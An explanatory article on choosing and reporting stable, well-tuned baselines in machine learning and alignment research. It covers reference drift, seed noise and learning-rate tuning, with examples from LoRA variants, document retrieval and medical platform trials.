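# Stable baselines for comparing machine learning and alignment methods

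## What a baseline is and what a comparison with it should show

In machine learning, a baseline, also called a reference method, is the method, model or procedure against which researchers compare a new one. When a paper reports that a technique makes a language model six points more honest, the six points are the difference between the score with the technique and the score with the baseline, so an error in either score changes the reported gain. The researchers may have tuned the baseline carelessly, run it with faulty code, or copied its score from an older paper that used a different test. The gain then includes the effects of these errors, and readers can't tell from the number alone how much of it comes from the new idea.

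This difficulty exists throughout machine learning. It is greater in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because honesty and harmlessness have no natural unit of measurement and the scores often come from another language model.

### The training methods under comparison

A few training methods appear in most alignment comparisons. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers further train a model on questions paired with good answers. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make such answers more likely.

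In reinforcement learning from rewards, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict what people prefer, or a program that checks whether an answer is right. (In the policy-gradient mathematics behind many of these algorithms, "baseline" means something unrelated: a value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to make its updates less noisy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.)

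Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate scorer during training. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. This copy, called the reference model, is part of the training method rather than a baseline, although the same model often serves as both.

LoRA needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and developers can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor.

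Developers often apply several methods in a row. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The natural baseline for each stage is the model produced by the previous stage.

### Why a score needs a comparison

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the 400-million-parameter Ettin encoder, to sort chatbot requests into safe and unsafe, as a safety filter does. After LoRA training, it scored 82.6% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe prompts and the share of unsafe prompts that a model labels correctly. That score is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the 50% that a program gets by answering "safe" to everything. They report balanced accuracy because the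 same program can score high on plain accuracy when unsafe prompts are rare. On ToxicChat, another of their test sets, it gets 92.7% of the labels right because only 7.3% of the prompts are toxic.

A baseline shows what would have happened without the new idea, which even a well-chosen measure cannot show on its own. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes an unusually clean comparison of this kind. It gave AI agents the source code $C$ of a research project and four hours to improve the training algorithm in it. It then ran the rewritten code $C'$ and the original $C$ through the same procedure, with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator, and counted an improvement only where $C'$ scored better than $C$. Since the two runs differ only in the code, a difference larger than the noise must come from the code. In more than two fifths of 290 attempts, the agent made the project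 worse, which nobody could have known from the agents' scores without the run of $C$.

### Three kinds of baseline

How good LoRA's 82.6% looks depends on what it is compared with. The same encoder scored 51.5% before any training, which is about what guessing gives, so training added 31 points. Comparing a result with the untrained or unmodified model in this way shows only that the intervention had an effect. Almost any sensible training would have produced much of this gain.

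A simple method is a harder test. Alderete and colleagues used prompting, asking Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model about twenty times larger, for a verdict on each prompt. It scored 76.8% without any training on the task, which shrinks LoRA's lead to 5.8 points. The best earlier method here, full fine-tuning of the same encoder, beat LoRA with a score of 84.6%.

Authors can be tempted to leave out the simple method, and the omission can be costly. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals, each of which proposed a new deep learning method. They had a language model write a modest predictor for each task, with no pretrained weights, no graphics processor and half an hour of running time, and computed

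$$\text{simple baseline strength} = \frac{M_{\text{simple}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

where each $M$ is a score and the trivial predictor is a fixed rule, such as always giving the most common answer. A value of 1 means that the modest predictor did as well as the published method. The median was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the value was 1 or more. For those twelve, the accuracy figure is no evidence in favour of the new architecture. Simple methods do not always suffice, though. On six tasks, all with raw sequences, structure strings or atomic coordinates as input, they recovered less than half of the distance. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, asks authors to include a simple, well-known baseline every time and to give it the same treatment as their own method.

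In alignment work, the choice of baseline can change a gain more than tenfold. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, rescaled a small fraction of a model's weights so that it would stay honest when told to lie. On one benchmark, the edited Llama-3.1-8B gave honest answers 87.7% of the time. The figure was 31.0% for the unedited model, 66.7% for the unedited model with an added instruction to be truthful, and 83.3% for activation steering, an earlier technique that adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it runs. The gains over these three baselines are 57, 21 and 4 points respectively.

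The strongest baseline can also differ between models. On OLMo-2-7B, steering reached only 53.8%, while the plain instruction reached 69.1%. Comparing the edit with steering alone would have shown a lead of almost 19 points on that model, but the lead over the best alternative was 3.4 points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues left out fine-tuning for honesty because they put its resource demands in a different class, so "best" here means best among methods that need no training.

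### The components of a baseline

A baseline's score depends on several components, and changing any one of them can change the score. A name such as "LoRA" or "the prompted model" is therefore not enough to determine it.

| Component | What it covers | In the prompt-safety comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the exact version of the starting model | Ettin encoder, 400M parameters |
| Data | training examples and test items, after cleaning | 29,095 training prompts, 1,709 test prompts |
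| Code | the training software, with its version and defaults | one program for all runs, with a frozen specification |
| Hyperparameters | settings chosen before training | learning rate 0.0002 for LoRA, 0.00002 for full fine-tuning; one pass over the data |
| Random seed | the number that starts the random choices of a run | 15 seeds for each method |
| Evaluation harness | the code that prompts the model, reads its answers and scores them | prompts cut at 256 tokens; balanced accuracy |
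| Judge | a language model that scores or compares answers | none; people had labelled the prompts |

Weights need an exact version because the owner of a public repository can replace the files and keep the name. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of how to train models out of telling users what they want to hear, pins every starting model to a fixed revision for this reason. Data can also differ from its description. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 prompts in the published test set also appeared in the training set, 34 with a different label, and removed the overlap before scoring. Lambert considers the starting model and the data far more important than the choice of algorithm within the DPO family. If that is right, two "DPO baselines" built on different models may differ more from each other than either does from competing methods.

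Differences in code are easier to overlook, because the relevant setting may be a default that nobody chose. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the OLMo 2 model, uses one fixed version of the Allen Institute's training software, which averages the training loss by default. The institute's own logged fine-tuning run of the model summed the loss instead. The study's treated model and its control both use the average, so the comparison between them is still valid. Comparing the treated model with the institute's released model would have mixed the effect of the treatment with the effect of the different loss.

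In the safety comparison, the harness changed the prompted 8B model's score. Its written verdicts scored 76.8%. When Alderete and colleagues instead checked whether the model found "safe" or "unsafe" more probable, the same weights scored 78.9%, a change as large as the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A judge that does the scoring also needs checking. In the honesty study, GPT-5.6 graded the final answers that a simple keyword search could not settle, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so during tuning. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and that swapping one judge for the other reversed none of the reported leads.

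### Stable and well understood

A baseline is stable if the same components give the same score, within known noise, whoever runs them. Alderete and colleagues could not guarantee identical results from two training runs even with the same seed, so another laboratory can expect to reproduce only the average and the spread. Across 15 seeds, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for the fully fine-tuned encoder and 2.0 points for the LoRA encoder. The finite test set adds uncertainty of about 0.9 points for a single run on 1,709 prompts.

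Given that noise, LoRA's deficit of 2.06 points is probably real but hard to measure precisely (90% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.95). Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. A laboratory that ran each method once could easily have gotten one of the other five LoRA runs and reported a tie.

Other gains are much larger than the noise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on training models to describe internal activations in words, reports DPO's improvement over the SFT model for each of five seeds. On one of its two measures, the mean improvement was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

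A baseline is stable if running it again gives the same number. It is well understood if we also know how much its results vary between runs, how it responds to tuning and what faults it has. Full fine-tuning of the Ettin encoder comes close to this. Its accuracy on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings) stayed between 85.9% and 86.8% at learning rates from one eighth of the usual rate up to the usual rate, and fell to 83.2% at five times the usual rate. LoRA was much more sensitive, and its accuracy dropped to 68.0% at five times its own usual rate. With both learning rates chosen by the same search, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, and LoRA's spread between seeds fell by two thirds. A method that beats LoRA at its usual rate on this task may therefore do so only because that rate suits LoRA poorly.

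These classifiers are known to flag too many harmless prompts as unsafe. Even the best of them, the fully fine-tuned encoder, flagged 27% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, compared with 2.6% for the prompted 8B model's written verdicts. A new filter that beats the encoder on the main test could still be worse in use if it flags more harmless prompts.

### Stable is not the same as strong

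A program that answers "safe" to everything is perfectly stable, because anyone can run it on any machine and get exactly the same score. But it is useless as a comparison because it is too easy to beat. A baseline's strength is how hard it is to beat under equal conditions, which is separate from its stability and depends largely on the effort put into it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a baseline strong if it was tuned with at least as much care and compute as the proposed method.

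A baseline can also be strong but unstable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing training pairs for a form of DPO in which the model keeps producing new answers during training and a judge labels some pairs of them. One was an elaborate rule for finding the most informative pairs, and the other was random choice. Random choice won about as often according to the judges, and the elaborate rule took about twenty times as long per cycle. Yet for one model, Gemma-2B, training on random pairs lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90, because the model collapsed under some seeds and not others. With the elaborate rule, accuracy rose by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Depending on the seed, a single run of the random baseline could have suggested that the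 elaborate rule prevented a collapse or that it only added computing time.

Strong systems from elsewhere are harder to compare with a new method because they usually ran under other conditions. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), which presents an AI agent for research engineering, separates "matched baselines", run with the same tasks and grading as the new system, from "contextual references" such as leaderboard entries. The references show the level others have reached, but they cannot support a claim about what caused the difference, because the underlying model or the surrounding software may differ too. A weak but stable baseline at least supports a narrow but true claim about how far the new method exceeds that particular procedure.

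### A description fixed in time

The word "baseline" has an older meaning in engineering that fits the need for stability well. In configuration management, the practice of tracking exactly what a complex system consists of, a baseline is an agreed description of the system at one point in time. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *baseline configuration* as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that can be changed only through a change-control procedure. Under this definition, everyone must mean the same thing by the baseline's name and any change must be recorded, but the system doesn't have to be good.

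The counterpart in machine learning is a reference implementation, one specified version of code, settings and data that stands for a method in comparisons. Stable-Baselines3 is a well-known collection of reference implementations of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Many baselines in published papers have had no reference implementation. In *Backing off towards simplicity* (2017), Smerity complained that researchers tuned their own models hard but often copied the baseline's score from one paper to the next.

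Readers cannot compare results from different papers without a shared reference. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined five methods for making language models more factually accurate and found that no starting model or test set was used in all five papers. To compare the methods, they first had to choose one untrained model, one way of generating answers and one judge.

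## What can be inferred when the reference changes

Running a reference method again takes time and computing power, so researchers often compare their own new measurement with an old, copied one. Write $N_{\text{now}}$ for the new method's score, $R_{\text{then}}$ for the reference's published score, and $R_{\text{now}}$ for the score the reference would get today, under the same conditions as the new method. Then

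$$\underbrace{N_{\text{now}} - R_{\text{then}}}_{\text{reported gain}} = \underbrace{(N_{\text{now}} - R_{\text{now}})}_{\text{true gain}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{now}} - R_{\text{then}})}_{\text{drift}}$$

Because $R_{\text{now}}$ cancels out, this holds whatever caused the drift, whether better tuning, a repaired bug, a reworded test prompt or a more lenient judge.

Suppose a reference scored 50 at publication and a new method scores 53 today. The new method's paper reports a gain of 3 points. Someone then reruns the reference under today's conditions and gets 54. The drift is 4 points and the true gain is −1, so the new method is worse than the reference, even though all three scores can be correct measurements.

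Without the rerun, we can't tell how much of the reported +3 is a true gain and how much is drift. It could be a true gain of 3 with no drift, or a true gain of −1 with a drift of 4. Drift can also hide progress. If a stricter judge had lowered the reference's score to 48, the true gain would have been 5.

### When an old score is still informative

A comparison with an old score establishes nothing about the gain if the drift is unknown and could be of any size. The limits of the scale bound the gain only loosely. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the reference in the example could now score anything in that range, so the true gain could be anywhere from −47 to +53.

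If somebody reruns the reference under the new conditions, a method's true gain is its score minus the reference's new score, and the old reference score is no longer needed. That gain applies only to those conditions. A method that leads by 5 points with today's test prompts might have led by 2 with the old ones, since a change in prompts can help one method more than another.

Even when the reference has changed, a reported gain shows that the new method is better if the gain is larger than the most the reference could have improved. If the reference cannot have improved by more than $b$ points, the true gain is at least the reported gain minus $b$. For example, with a reported gain of 3 points and a limit of 1, the new method is ahead by at least 2 points. With a limit of 4, it could be ahead or behind.

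A small drift occurred in research on document retrieval, the ranking of documents by relevance to a query. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, tuned an established search method and measured its average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. His best score in one set-up was 0.2991. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, repeated the measurement and got 0.3033 because the software had improved. They then used five neural networks, one at a time, to reorder the method's results.

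| Network added | Average precision | Gain over the published 0.2991 | Gain over the rerun 0.3033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 0.3152 | +0.0161 | +0.0119 |
| DUET | 0.3051 | +0.0060 | +0.0018 |
| KNRM | 0.3036 | +0.0045 | +0.0003 |
| DSSM | 0.3026 | +0.0035 | −0.0007 |
| CDSSM | 0.2995 | +0.0004 | −0.0038 |

All five networks score higher than the published reference, but two score lower than the rerun, and only DRMM's gain over the rerun is statistically significant. A reader who knew that software changes had moved the reference score by at most 0.005 could have trusted DRMM's lead without a rerun, but could not have told whether the last three networks improved the results or made them worse.

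### Earlier-enrolled controls in medical trials

Such a limit needs evidence of how far references drift, which medical researchers have measured. Researchers sometimes compare patients on a new treatment with patients who received the standard treatment years earlier, whose outcomes serve as the equivalent of a copied baseline score. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, examined 47 control groups from trials of childhood cancer treatments. They compared each group's outcome with what the trial's planners had expected, reasoning that a study without its own control group would have used that expectation as its reference.

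The control groups did better than the planners expected in 34 cases and worse in 12. On average they did 3.8 percentage points better, perhaps because supportive care, diagnosis and surgery had improved in the meantime. The new treatments had a median advantage of 2.0 points over the control group in the same trial and 6.5 points over the results the planners had expected from that group.

Subtracting 3.8 points from every historical comparison would not make each one accurate. The individual differences ranged from −23 to +34 points, and 18 of the 47 groups missed the expectation by at least 10 points in either direction. Part of this spread is chance, since many of the groups were small, and a planner's expectation is only a stand-in for real historical patients. Still, the average drift in a field does not tell us how large the drift in a single comparison could be.

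Statisticians have a more refined correction for platform trials, in which new drugs join while the trial is running and share one control group. For a drug that joins late, some control patients enrolled before it was available. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analysed the simplest case. The trial starts with a control group (arm 0) and one drug (arm 1), and a second drug joins in period 2. Writing $\bar y_{k,s}$ for the average outcome of arm $k$ in period $s$, they estimate the control outcome in period 2 as

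$$\tilde y_{0,2} = (1-\varrho)\,\bar y_{0,2} + \varrho\,\big[\bar y_{0,1} + (\bar y_{1,2} - \bar y_{1,1})\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the old control average plus the change seen in patients on the first drug, which was in the trial throughout. The weight $\varrho$ depends on the group sizes. If the control arm and the first drug have equal numbers of patients in both periods, $\varrho$ is 0.25, and the old patients reduce the variance of the control estimate by a quarter.

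The correction is unbiased, whatever the shape of the trend, if time affects every arm equally and its effect adds to the effect of the drug. But if patients on the first drug improve less over time than control patients do, the formula sets the control outcome too low and makes the second drug look better than it is. In simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, trials designed to approve a useless drug 2.5% of the time did so more than 10% of the time in some settings with unequal trends. Letting the first drug have its own trend in the model protects against this, but then the old control patients no longer contribute to the estimated effect, and most of the benefit of including them is lost. Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022), in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, point out that two other published corrections also estimate the trend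 from the other treatment arms.

A third method with scores from both periods can be used to estimate what the old reference would score today. Suppose the third method scored 60 when the reference scored 50, and scores 64 today. If the change in conditions affected both methods equally, the reference would now score 54. This assumption can easily be wrong. If the judge now rates long answers more highly than before, a wordy method's score will rise more than a terse one's. The choice of scale matters too, because a change that raises one method from 50% to 60% cannot raise another from 95% to 105%. Bridging runs, which score an old and a new reference side by side, need a similar assumption when researchers use them to convert older results.

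Even in medicine, where patients are scarce, regulators prefer a fresh comparison. The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends that the main analysis generally use only control patients who could have received the new drug when they enrolled. It allows rare exceptions, which the company and the regulator should agree on before the trial starts, so that the company can't wait to see how its control group did before deciding whether to add patients who enrolled earlier. The case for a fresh comparison is stronger in machine learning, because a laboratory that still has the reference's weights and code can usually run it again for the price of the computing.

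### Why gains over different references do not add up

A field's progress usually reaches readers as a series of papers, each with its own gain. Suppose that $n$ papers use the same test under the same conditions, so that there is no drift at all. Paper $k$ introduces a method with score $M_k$ and compares it with a reference that scores $R_k$. The progress from the first reference to the last method is

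$$M_n - R_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (M_k - R_k) \;-\; \sum_{k=2}^{n} (M_{k-1} - R_k)$$

The first sum adds up the reported gains. The second adds up the amounts by which each paper's reference falls short of the previous paper's method, and it is zero if every paper uses the previous paper's method as its reference. If three papers each go from 50 to 53, the reported gains add up to 9 points, but the second sum is 6 and the field has advanced by 3. When conditions also change between papers, each step from one paper to the next adds its own drift. This is why the published gains of the five factuality methods that Amatya and colleagues examined can't be added up.

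Combining the three methods in one system might not give 9 points either. They may all correct the same weakness in the reference, so that once one has been applied, the other two would add little. A gain over a weak reference therefore doesn't show that the same technique would improve a strong one.

### What happened in document retrieval

Retrieval researchers were well placed to notice the problem because TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations, had given them shared collections of documents, queries and relevance judgments, and had recorded the original participants' scores. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered the scores published on these collections at two major conferences, from 1998 to 2008 at one and from 2004 to 2008 at the other. Dozens of experiments claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, yet the scores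 showed little sign of rising over the decade. Many of the reference systems used for comparison were weaker than the median system in the original TREC evaluation.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues on the same survey, reports that the 108 papers used 83 different test collections. Researchers had made these by cutting up and recombining 11 originals, so few results were directly comparable. On one of the originals, the free search system Terrier scored 0.248, which beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Anyone could have downloaded Terrier and used it as the reference. Scores did rise over the years, however, on a task about finding the key web pages for a topic.

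The survey's finding about weak references still holds, but retrieval had improved somewhat, even though later readers sometimes cited the survey as proof that it had not improved at all. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*. The survey's best-known graphs combine results for short queries with results for long, detailed ones, which usually produced the highest TREC scores. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared short queries only with short queries, published methods had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection they plotted, and on some collections most of the methods had.

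Nine years after the survey, Lin looked at two new papers on neural ranking. The first reported 0.2971 for its best network, against 0.2865 for RM3, an established method that adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query. Lin carefully tuned his own version of RM3 on the same data split, and it scored 0.2973. This erased the network's lead of 0.0106, although the network stayed slightly ahead on a second measure. The second paper reported 0.272 for its network and described its reference methods, which scored 0.238 and 0.250, as very strong. RM3 scored 0.2991 in that comparison. Lin chose these papers as examples and did not claim that they were typical. The second paper's main experiments also used a different collection.

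Yang and colleagues searched the literature from 2005 to 2018 for results on the same collection, Robust04, and found 109 papers with usable scores. In 36 of them, the reference scored below the median of the original TREC participants, and in 65, even the paper's best result was below RM3 with its default settings. Only six papers reported a score above that of the best TREC system of 2004. The highest score dated from 2009, and later scores showed no upward trend.

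Yang and colleagues' experiment with the five networks also tested how well a gain carries over to a stronger reference. DRMM's published gain was 0.024, from 0.255 to 0.279. On top of the tuned RM3, it added 0.012, half the original gain. None of the other four networks added a gain distinguishable from chance. Yang and colleagues used a public toolkit's versions of the networks and little training data, so their result is weaker evidence about neural ranking with large amounts of data. These studies also describe the field as it was in 2019, when researchers were already reporting much higher scores for newer networks.

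Kharazmi and colleagues ran a larger test of whether gains carry over from one reference to another. They took 71 sets of search results from TREC participants and applied nine versions of techniques that reorder results to cover more of a query's possible meanings. The most successful version significantly improved 95% of the weak sets, 69% of the middling ones and 30% of the strong ones. Seven of the nine improved none of the strong sets, and several made some of them significantly worse. The strong sets still had room for improvement, since an ideal reordering scored 24% higher on average than the techniques did. Armstrong and colleagues had found that gains from older techniques, such as word stemming, did add up on average, though not in every combination. Kharazmi and colleagues suggest that early techniques had effects large enough to show against almost any reference, whereas the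 smaller gains of later techniques need a more demanding test.

### Noise between runs

Rerunning the reference removes the drift but not the variation between seeds, and a difference between two single runs includes the noise from both. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a laboratory runs each method $n$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

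Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of cases when there is no real difference and detects a real gain $g$ in 80% of cases. For that, the gain must be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{g^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

runs of each method. With a standard deviation of 2.27 points, a little more than the 2.0 points between LoRA runs in the prompt-safety comparison, a laboratory needs about 20 runs of each method to detect a gain of 2 points. To detect a gain of 1 point it needs about 80.

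Choosing the best of several runs makes the problem worse. With the same standard deviation, the best of five runs averages 2.6 points above the method's true mean. A paper that compares its own method's best of five seeds with the reference's average over seeds will therefore show, on average, a gain of 2.6 points even when the two methods are equally good.

The formula is unreliable when it gives a very small number of runs. For the fully fine-tuned safety classifier, whose standard deviation was only 0.4 points, it gives 0.64 runs for a gain of 2 points. Even one run of each method would not be enough for a test, because the spread cannot be estimated from a single run. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, while in practice researchers estimate it from the same few runs. They then have to use the $t$ distribution, which requires a larger difference because the estimate is uncertain. With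 two runs of each method, the threshold for significance is 4.30 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. For a gain of 2.8 standard deviations, the formula gives two runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, but the actual chance is about 35%. Getting above 80% takes four runs of each method.

A pilot study with a few runs doesn't solve this. After three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Since the formula squares the standard deviation, the calculated number of runs could be too low by a factor of almost 40. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, so they can be badly wrong for a method that usually works but occasionally collapses, as training on random pairs did with Gemma-2B.

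A stable reference can halve the number of new runs a comparison needs, from about 20 to about 10 in the example. This happens when other laboratories have already run the reference so often that its average is practically known, so only the new method adds noise to the comparison. Like the earlier patients in a platform trial, the old runs make the estimate more precise but bias it if conditions have changed.

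Noise also affects the measurement of drift. In the invented example, suppose that 50, 53 and 54 each came from a single run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the reference's rise from 50 to 54 could be chance rather than drift. The new method's 1-point deficit doesn't show that it is worse, either. The rerun has removed the evidence for a 3-point gain, and finding out which method is better will take more runs of both.

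## Tuning: how a poorly tuned reference creates a gain

A laboratory can rerun the reference under current conditions with many seeds and still report a false gain if the reference's hyperparameters are poorly tuned. Extra seeds average out the noise between runs but don't correct a bad setting. In the prompt-safety comparison, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by two points at the usual learning rates but matched it once the same search had chosen both rates.

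The learning rate usually matters more than any other setting. It controls how far training moves the weights after each batch of examples. If the rate is very low, the model has learned little by the time training ends, and if it is very high, each step overshoots and training can collapse. The score peaks somewhere in between, and each method has its own curve of score against learning rate.

### Two methods at one learning rate

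*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for plain LoRA and several variants. One variant, PiSSA, differs from LoRA only in where training starts. LoRA starts with the matrix $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, while PiSSA builds both from the strongest components of the original weight matrix. Lee and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems with each method and averaged the accuracy over three runs.

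| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 21.48 | 38.13 | +16.65 |
| $6.3\times10^{-6}$ | 31.94 | 48.11 | +16.17 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 48.37 | 49.43 | +1.06 |
| $6.3\times10^{-5}$ | 49.27 | 48.44 | −0.83 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 49.60 | 43.84 | −5.76 |
| $6.3\times10^{-4}$ | 47.08 | 34.37 | −12.71 |
| $2\times10^{-3}$ | 1.27 | 17.35 | +16.08 |

Training both methods at $6.3\times10^{-6}$ would show a gain of 16 points for PiSSA over LoRA, while training both at $2\times10^{-4}$ would show a loss of almost 6. Their best scores are nearly the same, 49.60 for LoRA and 49.43 for PiSSA, but PiSSA reaches its best score at a tenth of LoRA's learning rate.

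Write $s_N(\eta)$ and $s_R(\eta)$ for the scores of the new method and the reference at learning rate $\eta$, and $s_N^*$ and $s_R^*$ for their peaks. Then

$$s_N(\eta) - s_R(\eta) = (s_N^* - s_R^*) + \underbrace{(s_R^* - s_R(\eta))}_{\text{reference's shortfall}} - \underbrace{(s_N^* - s_N(\eta))}_{\text{new method's shortfall}}$$

At a learning rate of $6.3\times10^{-6}$, LoRA scores 17.66 points below its peak and PiSSA scores 1.32 below its own. PiSSA's peak is 0.17 points lower than LoRA's, so PiSSA appears to gain 17.66 − 1.32 − 0.17 = 16.17 points. Using the same rate for both methods distorts the comparison little when both are near their peaks. At $3.6\times10^{-5}$, for example, PiSSA leads by only 0.28 points.

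Tuning errors can favour either method, but published ones probably favour the new method more often. Its developers have usually found a setting at which it works before they run the reference, and a comparison that their method loses is less likely to be published.

### Why the peaks lie at different rates

Suppose that the loss, the error that training reduces, rises from its minimum along one direction as $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so a step of gradient descent takes $w$ to

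$$w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

With $\eta = 1/\lambda$ the step lands exactly on the minimum. With $\eta$ above $2/\lambda$ it overshoots to a point farther from the minimum than where it started, and the next step makes matters worse. A real model has many directions with different curvatures, and the steepest one limits the rate for all of them:

$$\eta^* \propto \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

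Here $\eta^*$ is the best learning rate and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives.

The starting point matters because the effect of a small change in $A$ on the product $BA$ depends on the size of $B$. In PiSSA, $B$ is already large when training begins, so the same step in $A$ changes the model much more than in plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues estimated that the largest curvature at the start of training is about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, which is consistent with PiSSA's best learning rate being ten times lower.

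The match is looser for other variants. LoRA-GA, which chooses its starting matrices from the gradient of the original weights, had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a learning rate only 18 times lower. The relation is derived for plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, so it is unlikely to hold exactly in these experiments, which used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each gradient. The curvature also changes during training. The relation can therefore help narrow the search for a good learning rate, but the search is still necessary.

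The best learning rate also depends on the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. When Lee and colleagues trained another small model, Gemma-3-1B, LoRA's best rate rose from $2\times10^{-4}$ with batches of 16 to $1.1\times10^{-3}$ with batches of 128. At a fixed rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, LoRA scored 0.9 points higher than PiSSA with batches of 16 but 3.7 points lower with batches of 128. A lab that copies a well-tuned learning rate but changes the batch size may therefore no longer have a well-tuned reference.

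### LoRA against its variants

Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers that proposed a variant of LoRA and compared it with the original, to find out how often researchers in this field tune the reference. They counted the learning rate as tuned only if the researchers had tried at least three values for plain LoRA on a language model that generates text. By this standard, 46 of the 64 papers compared the methods at a fixed learning rate. Only one paper varied learning rate, batch size and rank (the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$) for the reference.

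The standard is strict in places. Lee and colleagues did not count the searches that some papers ran on smaller models of a different type. But many of the papers that passed reported only the best result, so readers can't check whether the range of learning rates included the one at which LoRA performs best.

They then re-tested LoRA and nine variants, searching learning rates across three orders of magnitude for each. On Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' peak scores were within 0.84 points of one another. GraLoRA came first, 0.02 points ahead of LoRA-GA, and OLoRA came last. Much of this spread could be noise. Single runs near the peaks had a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a point, so even ten equally good methods, each averaged over three runs, would spread over about 0.44 points on average.

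Smaller sets of variants gave similar results on other models. Their peak scores spanned 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, 1.75 for Llama-2-7B on programming and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on mathematics, though Lee and colleagues ran each Llama setting only once. Some differences depended on rank. On Gemma, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, but led by 0.33 points at rank 256. Advantages of this size may be real in particular settings, but they are much smaller than the double-digit gains that an unsuitable learning rate can produce.

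*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran a separate re-test of twenty variants on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, and plain LoRA scored 52.82. Across eight rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, LoRA peaked at 75.51 and the best variant, LoRA+, peaked at 75.59. With each method at its best rate, LoRA-GA's lead over LoRA was therefore at most 0.08 points, or one of the test's 1,319 questions, compared with 11.24 points at the lowest rate.

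Comparing methods at a high learning rate can be just as misleading. In a further experiment at rank 128, LoRA peaked at 76.57 and LoRA-GA at 75.82. At a rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, LoRA with a scaling factor $s$ of 2 collapsed to 1.29, while LoRA-GA scored 71.42. With a scaling factor of 1/8, LoRA scored 76.12 at that same rate, one of the best results in the experiment. A description of the LoRA baseline that gives only the learning rate could therefore refer to either result.

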